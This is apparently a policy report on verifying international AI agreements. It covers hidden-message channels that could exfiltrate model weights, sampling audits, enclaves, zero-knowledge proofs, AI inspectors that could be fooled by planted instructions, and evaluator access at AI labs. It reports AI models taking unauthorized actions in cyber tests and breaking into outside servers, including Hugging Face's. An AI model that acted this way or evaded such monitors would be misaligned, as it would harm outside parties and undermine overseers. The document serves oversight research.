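The owner can also hide messages in the small mismatches that a check by re-running must tolerate. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, so a re-run may not match the original exactly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts the room for hidden messages at about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could smuggle out 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a 1-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-runs would remove this room, and Cankaya argues that they are possible if the owner records the chip type, the software versions, how the chips shared the work, and how many requests they processed together. Those records go only into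 the sealed room, but owners guard this kind of engineering detail.

Storing a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 chips would take at most about 1,260 petabytes, or some €22.5 million of hard disks, which is less than 1% of what such a data center costs. Cankaya's target for the whole system is under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally under 1%, but this is not an estimate of what it would cost.

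Nobody has built the whole system. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to tap and time its network traffic, and researchers have built equipment that strips hidden messages from 100-gigabit links. But the tap for AI verification exists only as a design and a partial software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits a second. A demonstration device would probably take a small team of engineers a few months to build.

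### How many checks are enough

Re-running everything would double the owner's computing, so the inspector checks a random sample. If a share p of the work units break the rule and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1% and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95.1%.

| Checks | Chance of a catch if 1% of units break the rule | Chance if 0.1% do |
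|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data center. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. Three hundred checks would open one request in 57 million, and only inside the sealed room. For an owner, this is probably the design's best feature, because the inspector gains a lot of confidence from very little material.

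Sampling works much less well for rare violations. If one request in a million broke the rule, the fleet would commit 17,000 violations a day, and the inspector would need about 3 million checks for a 95% chance of finding one. A large training run occupies enough of a data center to show up in a small sample, but a single conversation could break a ban on helping someone design a weapon. The formula also assumes that no check misses a violation. If checks miss one violation in five, the chance of catching one with 300 checks falls from 95% to 91%.

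### When an honest computation fails

An inspector can't tell from a failed check alone what caused it. The owner may have lied, a stray particle may have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have a bug. A cheat could therefore blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every malfunction as cheating.

If one honest unit in 1,000 failed for technical reasons, an audit of 300 units would have a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm. An inspector who ran one audit a day would get false alarms on about 95 days a year, so a single mismatch would be very weak evidence of cheating.

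Cankaya replies that the parties should test the system beforehand to learn which faults are normal, then agree on investigative steps that end in a finding of either error or malice. Counting mismatches also helps tell the two apart. In 3,000 checks, an honest owner with that fault rate would have about three failures, while an owner who also broke the rule in 1% of units would have about 33, a difference that chance would hardly ever produce. The parties could also repeat a failed check, which should clear a mismatch caused by a fault in the re-run but not one caused by a fault in the original computation.

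This reply works for violations that are common compared with faults, but it reduces secrecy because each step of an investigation discloses more information. An honest owner with unreliable machines would therefore reveal more than one with reliable ones. An inspector might even try to cause faults to see more. Cankaya leaves the procedure to later work, and negotiating it may be as hard as building the hardware.

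### Confidential computing in practice

Confidential computing is much further along. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive the keys for its certificates. The chip encrypts everything in a protected area called an enclave and signs a hash of the software running there. Two parties can load secrets into the same enclave once both have checked the software.

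In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced such a test at Google DeepMind, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supplied secret test questions from the industry consortium MLCommons on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. The model and the questions went into an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI never held the model's weights, and Google was not supposed to see the questions. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions.

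The method also lets either side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. This proved too much work in the Gemini test, so AVERI accepted that some of Google's code would stay closed to inspection. Google also owned the cloud and ran the service that verified the enclave's certificate. Enclaves are meant to protect users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude, but here the cloud company was also the inspected party. The test is good evidence that the method works between organizations that already cooperate, but weak evidence that it would stop a party determined to cheat.

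It was still a large advance on the 2024 trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI institute, which ran the old model GPT-2 on five rows of data. Harack thought that approach could already be applied at scale. Trask and colleagues found that the time people spent on legal agreements and code review had replaced computing cost as the main obstacle.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, stress the need to examine a model's internals because questions and answers alone may miss hidden dangers. Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Farrell works, has since tested this kind of examination inside an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), writing for Tinfoil, which hosted the test, report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters,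 on eight Nvidia H200 chips while a tool copied out the model's internal values. Confidential computing added 33% to 38% to the running time.

Their breakdown gives 33.4% for GLM-5.1 and 38.3% for what appears to be another model, with these timings:

| Setup | Without enclave | With enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Slow mode that the tool needs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
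| Slow mode with the tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

An enclave barely slows the calculations on the AI chip, but it encrypts the link to the ordinary processor that gives the chip its instructions. Normally the chip replays a recorded sequence and needs few instructions. The tool switches off the recording, and in this slow mode many more messages cross the encrypted link. The time rises almost fivefold from the top left of the table to the bottom right, mostly because of the slow mode rather than the enclave. Better tools could reduce both slowdowns, for instance by using the slow mode only for the layers under study.

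Other figures for the performance loss vary widely, and most come from companies that sell the technology. Tinfoil (2026) quotes Nvidia as promising "nearly identical throughput" on its Blackwell chips. Phala, which also sells enclave computing, reports losses of 13% to 22% for ordinary models on the newer B300 and up to 25% for mixture-of-experts models. It adds that the relative loss grows as chips get faster, because the encrypted link doesn't keep up. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed the lack of support for more than one chip as the main limit. The Pour Demain test used eight chips, but a frontier training run uses thousands.

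The larger doubt for a treaty is whether the technology is secure enough. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes that confidential computing cannot secure a whole system by itself. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so China would have to trust a rival's companies. Harack considers the technology probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, which seems reasonable.

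Even if the hardware is secure, an inspector who can keep sending new queries can piece together secrets through the permitted interface. A certificate doesn't prevent this, because it describes the software at the start. *INTCC* (2026) treats such users as a separate threat, along with auditors who could steal trade secrets from a detailed record of what ran. A log of everything that leaves the system is a partial remedy. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the exact content, recipient and reason before it releases anything, and that slowed an AI agent's tasks by about 0.5%. The system is meant for customers of AI services, but an inspected company could use such a log to see exactly what the inspector took. The log would not record anything that leaked through timing, and the company would learn of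 a loss only afterward.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and their limits

The owner computes a zero-knowledge proof that a committed model produced a given output, and the inspector checks it on equipment that never receives the secret data. Both sides need to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it, not each other's hardware.

The proofs take a lot of computation. In a test that Cankaya cites, one Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving only a sample of passes is more practical. At that speed, 300 proofs would take about 2.8 chip-days. If proving time grows with the square root of the model's size, as it roughly did in the test, a model 100 times larger would need 28 chip-days, which is trivial for a fleet of 200,000 chips. But that projection goes far beyond the model sizes anyone has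 tested.

Standard proofs hide the weights but reveal the architecture, including the number of layers, which outsiders otherwise spend large sums to estimate. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture of image-recognition networks. Proofs work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips round fractions, so a proof may describe a close copy of the computation instead of the one that took place. Nobody has yet reproduced a chip's exact rounding inside a proof.

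Some checks need an answer from outside the computation, such as an expert's judgment or a laboratory test. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no method can make all such checks zero-knowledge, even if the checker is allowed to take much longer than the original computation did.

For example, a company might claim that its secret molecule passes every laboratory test but refuse to reveal the structure. A dishonest company could choose any molecule, invent perfect results for it and follow the honest procedure exactly, so its messages would look just like those of an honest one. The checker can catch the cheating only by asking the laboratory about that molecule, which requires knowing the structure.

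This does not affect a cap on training compute, because adding up operations requires no outside opinion. It could affect a rule against dangerous models if experts have to judge the answers. The theorem shows only that some checks of this kind must leak. Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around it: the expert or laboratory signs each answer, and the owner proves that it holds valid signatures. The inspector then learns only the conclusion, but the signer sees the secret, so both sides need a signer they trust.

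### Monitors on chips and AI inspectors

Chip makers could build monitoring into the processor. The H100 already has keys fused in at the factory and can certify its software. A report containing only a certificate would reveal little, but both sides would have to trust the designer and the factory. Cankaya, like Harack and colleagues, advises against relying on this. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can weaken a chip by changing the trace impurities in its silicon. The change adds no circuits and is nearly invisible even under an electron microscope.

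A probe beside existing chips could instead test their memory. It would fill the memory with random data, then request random pieces of it within a deadline. A machine still holding a hidden model would have to fetch some pieces from disk, which takes microseconds instead of about 100 nanoseconds. The inspector would learn that the memory held nothing else, but not what it had held before. Wiping the fast memory of a large group of chips would interrupt work for tens of minutes, and wiping the disks would take hours. The engineering company Amodo Design has run early experiments, but apparently nobody has shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's.

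Other rules require someone to understand what a model was used for, and AI systems could do some of that work. *Agentic Witnessing* limits its AI auditor to replying true, false, unsure or error. Hausenloy and Li built another prototype from Anthropic's Claude. It reads data such as power use and temperature, decides whether chips are being used for training, and returns a verdict with a confidence level and reasons. The confidence level and reasons help the inspector but also reveal more information. A confidence figure from 0 to 100 can carry more than 6 bits, and written reasons can carry far more.

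The owner has to trust that the AI inspector won't encode secrets in its replies, and the other side has to trust that the owner can't fool the inspector, for instance with hidden instructions to report that all is well. Running an AI reviewer on a small sample should cost little, but the prototypes so far are only demonstrations. Nobody has shown that an AI inspector can withstand a state that has practiced attacking a copy of it.

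### A data center that both sides have verified

In Harack's plan for a neutral data center, the owner would run its work at its own site on hardware that produces commitments. It would then bring selected data to the jointly overseen center, where the commitments would show whether the data were genuine. The inspector could also bring secret tests, because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself be dangerous, and an owner who knew the questions could train the model to pass.

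Cankaya prefers to put a sealed room, perhaps as small as three racks, in each of the owner's data centers, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. A shared site would need fewer guards and fewer sets of trusted equipment, but data would have to travel there, and one break-in could expose many owners. Both arrangements depend on the computers not sharing a flaw, and on people who can install and power them without tampering. Neither arrangement exists yet, and no one has published a reliable cost for either. For the most secret military models, a sealed room in the owner's building seems easier to accept.

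### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they named no algorithms but said that they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected. Nobody outside a small group can yet say which verification designs are at risk, or how seriously.

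A weak hash function could harm both sides. An owner who could prepare two records with the same hash could run a forbidden program and later produce the innocent record. If an inspector could recover the contents of records from their hashes, they could read years of stored commitments. The network tap design uses SHA-256 or SHA-3, and the signature method of Chiesa and colleagues also needs a sound hash function. The post-quantum standards use functions from the same two families, so the announcement probably doesn't mean that either family is broken.

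Signatures may be a greater worry than encryption, because chip certificates generally use older elliptic-curve methods that the new standards are meant to replace. Someone who could forge a certificate could make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave and collect whatever the other side sent it. Chipmakers might fix this with new firmware, but some chips may need replacing. Weak encryption would expose data to anyone who had recorded it in transit, but Cankaya's design largely avoids this by keeping confidential data in the building. Some families of zero-knowledge proofs, including zk-STARKs, already offer post-quantum security, though their proofs are longer.

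Designers could make each commitment with two unrelated hash functions, so that a cheat would have to break both to swap a record. But this would not help keep the record secret, since an inspector would need to reverse only one of the hashes to read it.

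## Access that AI companies and governments have accepted so far

Most of these filters are still prototypes, so AI companies that admit outsiders today protect their secrets mainly by choosing whom to let in, what to show them and what to let them publish. Most of this access is voluntary, and the outsiders usually come from the company's own country or a close ally.

### What outside evaluators have received

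Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. By 2025 both companies were also letting government testers use versions with safeguards removed.

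Testers want these versions because a model's refusals would hide what it can do. But such tests can do damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the British institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. After such an incident, a company can reasonably ask for a say in how inspectors run its model, but it could use that say to weaken the test.

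Private evaluators have gained access more gradually. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory in London, tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024 without seeing the model's hidden reasoning. By July 2026, when Højmark and colleagues published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Apollo and OpenAI were jointly studying versions of o3 that customers never see, taken from different stages of a single training run.

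The best-documented access terms are those given to METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). They also supplied non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. In a separate three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research looked for gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents.

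METR's longest visit was to Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

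On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team's six members get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

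| METR's work in 2026 | What METR received | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | Internal models, raw chains of thought, non-public information | Could redact its own information or withdraw silently, but not block the joint report |
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
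| Eleven weeks at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and interviews | Could redact any non-public information, and redacted a lot |
| Arrangement with Anthropic announced in October | Laptops, offices, internal tools | No veto; can redact only within preset categories |

Even preparing for an evaluator can uncover problems. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude broke into real outside systems. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found a fourth case in a set that the scan had missed, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

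Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment to slow AI development verifiable. The first evidence is mixed. METR saw enough data to be confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration. But Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety. METR had not reached a conclusion on that division. The check was probably the closest any of these evaluators came to what a compute agreement would require, because it concerned what the chips were used for.

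### What evaluators may publish

Evaluators usually see more than they can publish, and the unpublished material can change their conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

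Anthropic redacted nothing from that review but a lot from the results of the eleven-week visit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The difference makes sense, because the reviewers in October had only one report to draw on, whereas the team inside the company had seen Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of its bottlenecks. METR's opinion was better informed because of the deeper access, but the public could see less of the evidence behind it.

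METR could at least say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, similarly lets developers remove trade secrets from their safety documents before publication, but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years.

A public summary can mislead without being false. The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had less than doubled the speed of the company's research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR therefore agreed that the catastrophic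 risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Uncertain measurements are a problem for any intermediary that may report only whether a party is over or under a limit. METR's later estimate of the speed-up in benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With a limit of 2, an answer of "under" would have hidden most of what METR knew, including that the true figure could be above 2. An over-or-under answer suits a compute cap better, because the total compute used in a training run is much easier to measure.

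METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists the internal material that Anthropic shared for an earlier review, including monitoring results and survey questions. In the original version of that review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from the model was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a no. For another review, of a report on sabotage risks, METR (2026) received the passages cut from the public version and assessed whether the cuts were justified.

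METR openly describes the pressure on it. Any company in its four-company pilot could have dropped out without the public knowing. METR pushed back on redactions only when they mattered a lot, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central. It also acknowledges that it could lose access later if it criticizes redactions.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and has social ties to people at AI companies, some of whom work in the same building. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal powers. The criticism is right about METR's authority but less convincing about its results, since METR has repeatedly published findings that embarrass Anthropic.

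In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries instead that if evaluators give only their opinions, others cannot challenge the reasoning or develop standards from it. Cotra notes that companies do not yet make standardized, verifiable claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. The objection is strongest for broad questions, such as whether a model is safe, and weakest for numerical rules.

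### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

An evaluator's findings also depend on what employees feel free to say. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

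The three dismissed researchers gave a different account. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

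OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right. Whatever the reason, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with an evaluator may well say less to the next one. Charnock and colleagues expected embedded inspectors to hear things that staff would not report formally, and inspectors could lose this benefit even if their written rights stayed the same. An AI agreement could reduce the problem by listing the subjects that employees may discuss and protecting those who keep to the list. It would also have to specify who decides whether an employee has broken confidentiality, since a company that decides alone can punish a witness on that ground.

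### Audit duties in Europe, Illinois and the White House commitments

The EU AI Act gives a public authority the strongest formal access. If a developer's documents are not enough, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

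The Act also limits what officials may do with this access. They may request only the data they strictly need, must protect trade secrets and source code, and must delete the data when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it does not show whether a state would give others access to its own secrets.

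Developers that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary EU code of practice, published in 2025, agree to give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models. This includes chains of thought, where these exist, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The code allows exceptions, for instance if a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe.

Illinois passed the first US state law requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, so nobody yet knows how much companies will show the auditors or how often they will invoke trade secrets.

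The federal arrangement is voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire theirs by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

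The accord also does not specify how companies should pay for independent scrutiny. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators but says pooled or government funding would be better. METR took no payment for its eleven weeks, only free use of Anthropic's models. One member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic during that period and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague who had no such conflict reviewed that person's work. A government worried about leaks would probably prefer a ban on such offers.

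### Arrangements that limit what people see

Several arrangements can limit exposure without new technology. Companies and governments have tried some of them on AI systems, but never between rival states.

| Arrangement | How it limits exposure | Use for AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary | One body sees the secrets and reports an agreed finding | Used between companies and the public |
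| Escrow | Secrets stay sealed unless agreed conditions are met | Proposed for treaties |
| Vetted auditors | Background checks keep out likely spies | Used by governments for their own staff |
| Split roles | Each person sees only part of the secret | Used in a few tests |
| Agreed nationality | Each side can exclude people it distrusts | Proposed |

METR already acts as a trusted intermediary when it reads a private report and publishes only its conclusions. In March 2026, however, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An intermediary between the United States and China would hold far more valuable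 secrets and face both countries' intelligence services.

With escrow, a developer would deposit training logs or weights in a sealed system that opens only if a dispute arises. The rule for opening it matters most. Suppose there are five keyholders, two from the accusing state, two from the accused state and one neutral. If any three can open the deposit, the accusing state needs only the neutral holder's agreement, and the accused state may fear a politically motivated request. If four must agree, the accused state can block every request because at least one of its holders has to consent. Negotiators on challenge inspections faced the same choice. Nobody can confirm that a deposit is genuine until someone opens it, so the parties might also have to agree to open a few at random.

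Vetting and split roles have worked together in at least one sensitive case. From 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested whether Claude would reveal knowledge useful for nuclear weapons. Its cleared staff ran the tests in a classified setting and gave Anthropic general findings, without the nuclear secrets behind them. The double-blind Gemini test also divided the secrets, but relied on an enclave as well as people. When the work is divided, however, an auditor who sees only power records and another who sees only staff lists may both miss a hidden project that the two records together would reveal.

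Vetting reassures a rival less when each state vets its own people, because the rival would trust the inspectors' competence but not their loyalty. Arms control treaties have dealt with this by letting each side object to named inspectors, and the Brazilian-Argentine agency sends Brazilians to inspect Argentine plants and Argentines to inspect Brazilian ones. Nobody has publicly reported an inspection of a frontier AI company that used agreed nationality rules.

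A neutral inspectorate would have to be built up over time. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) examines who did the checking under 31 arms control agreements. In agreements among many states, the parties' own inspectors handled 53% of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty 26%, and an existing outside body 21%. Institutions handled nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections. They tended to have access to wider areas, while states that inspected each other examined particular items more closely. The paper recommends that governments first oversee the companies in their own countries while preparing an international body. That would create trained staff and tested rules, but the other side would have to take the first results on trust.

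### What the United States and China have discussed

American and Chinese leaders talked about AI several times in 2026, but neither government has announced an agreement on inspections. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel depends on states volunteering information, but using it could give them practice in deciding what they can disclose, especially if an accident affected both countries.

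In Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that the United States and China had agreed that they needed some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to China's account, the countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Such a promise would also be among the hardest to verify, because inspectors would need to see how military command systems work and could not be sure that the military would use them the same way in a war.

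Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., November 24, 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that each side could check. It divides verification into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. These seem to correspond roughly to people examining records and sites, technical evidence that a claim is true, and checks built into chips or data centers.

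Oversight could probably start soonest, because it mainly needs people and rules. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. Their paper shows that Chinese and Western specialists can agree on a description of the problem, but it does not commit any government to opening a data center.

### What domestic access predicts about access for a rival

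The practical burden of inspection seems bearable. Anthropic has kept operating with six outsiders in its offices, and four competitors let the same evaluator, METR, use their internal models within a month. No public evidence shows that METR leaked any company's secrets. But this record covers less than a year, and a successful theft might not be known.

Redactions are a better guide to what a company would hide from a rival than the access it grants. Anthropic trusts METR with information that it would not let other developers read, and a Chinese inspector could pass the same information to Chinese developers. Anthropic names compute and training information as examples of what it cannot publish, and an inspector would use those figures to check a cap on training compute. The preset categories for redaction also include information about model architecture, which would reveal the number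 of parameters. For the 6 × 10^25 FLOP run in the earlier example, METR could probably read the figures and confirm the total, but neither method of calculating the total would be acceptable if the figures went to Beijing.

AI companies have already accepted some foreign access. American companies let a British government institute test their models with safeguards off, Singapore's institute took part in the double-blind tests, and companies that sell in Europe face a regulator with the right to request source code. But Britain and Singapore are friendly governments, European courts can enforce confidentiality, and the companies gain customers or credibility in return. An inspector from a rival state would offer a company none of these benefits. The company's government would receive the main benefit, evidence about the rival's AI, so it might have to compensate the company or compel it to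 cooperate.

Many of China's leading developers publish their models' weights, so CAISI could test DeepSeek's models in 2025 without an inspection agreement. Anyone can count the parameters of a published model, so an inspector would need only the number of training tokens to estimate its training compute. American companies keep their best weights secret, so the same inspection would expose more new information about an American model than about an open Chinese one. Inspections of data centers and military programs could instead expose more about China, because American companies and newspapers often publish more on these subjects.

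Domestic practice is least informative about those military programs. None of the evaluators' agreements described here opened a defense ministry's AI systems to a foreign inspector, and a company's consent would not be enough to do so. Treaties have sometimes allowed much more access than domestic practice when each side wanted to see the other's weapons. The Soviet Union, for example, let Americans monitor the gate at Votkinsk. A government might therefore admit a rival to places where it would never allow a nonprofit, but only in exchange for similar access and if its own laws permitted the visit.

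## Export controls and secrecy laws that bar foreign inspectors

A company that admits a rival state's inspector could break its own country's laws. Under US law, an engineer who shows source code to a foreign visitor has exported it, even if nothing leaves the room. In China, a company may need official approval before it gives data to a foreign authority. These laws limit what a foreign inspector could lawfully see in December 2026. A treaty might allow more access, because governments have changed or waived such laws for inspectors before.

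### How a look can become an export

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian items that could have military uses. Its rules, set out in *Part 734*, cover nearly everything in the United States except information that its owner has published. An export usually means sending something abroad, but releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

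A release can happen by sight or in conversation, so an inspector receives an export if looking at equipment or hearing an engineer explain it reveals technology or source code that the rules cover. Reading training code on a screen clearly would reveal it. Counting racks probably would not, so an inspector could walk through a whole data center without receiving an export.

Under U.S. export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign visitor counts as an export to the visitor's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, regardless of who employs them. Releasing it to a Chinese citizen who works for an international body in Vienna is an export to China. If that person later became a permanent resident of Austria, it would be an export to Austria. The rules do not treat lawful permanent residents of the United States as foreign nationals, as an essay in the Harvard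 Law Review points out. A government worried about spies would want a stricter test than most recent citizenship or residency.

Whether the owner needs a license depends on the technology and the country. BIS lists the controlled items and the reasons for controlling each one. Unlisted technology can usually go to China without a license, unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted, as with military intelligence. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a company's lawyers would probably refuse any request they weren't sure was legal.

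Inspectors also have to report what they find, and each step of that needs its own export-control check. An inspector who takes notes on the code back to Vienna is making an ordinary export to Austria. If a colleague from a third country then reads the notes, that is a deemed reexport to the colleague's country.

Encryption partly solves this problem. Under the same rules, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if it stays encrypted from end to end, no third party gets the means to decrypt it, and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An inspectorate could therefore hold encrypted American training logs in Vienna, but giving it the key could require the same permission as giving it the unencrypted logs.

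### What the United States controls now

In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the list. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the new entry covered models with non-public weights that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The cap in the earlier example is the same, so a Chinese inspector would have needed a license to receive the weights of any model that exceeded it.

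The Commerce Department never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and formally did so in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the entry for weights has been removed. Advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology remain controlled.

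Ordinary training code also seems to be unlisted, unless it contains something listed, such as certain encryption technology. A Chinese inspector could probably read unlisted code today without an export license if the owner agreed. This is strange because training methods are among the secrets that companies guard most closely. The United States has mainly used export controls to try to keep China from getting chips, and companies have protected their own code without help from the law.

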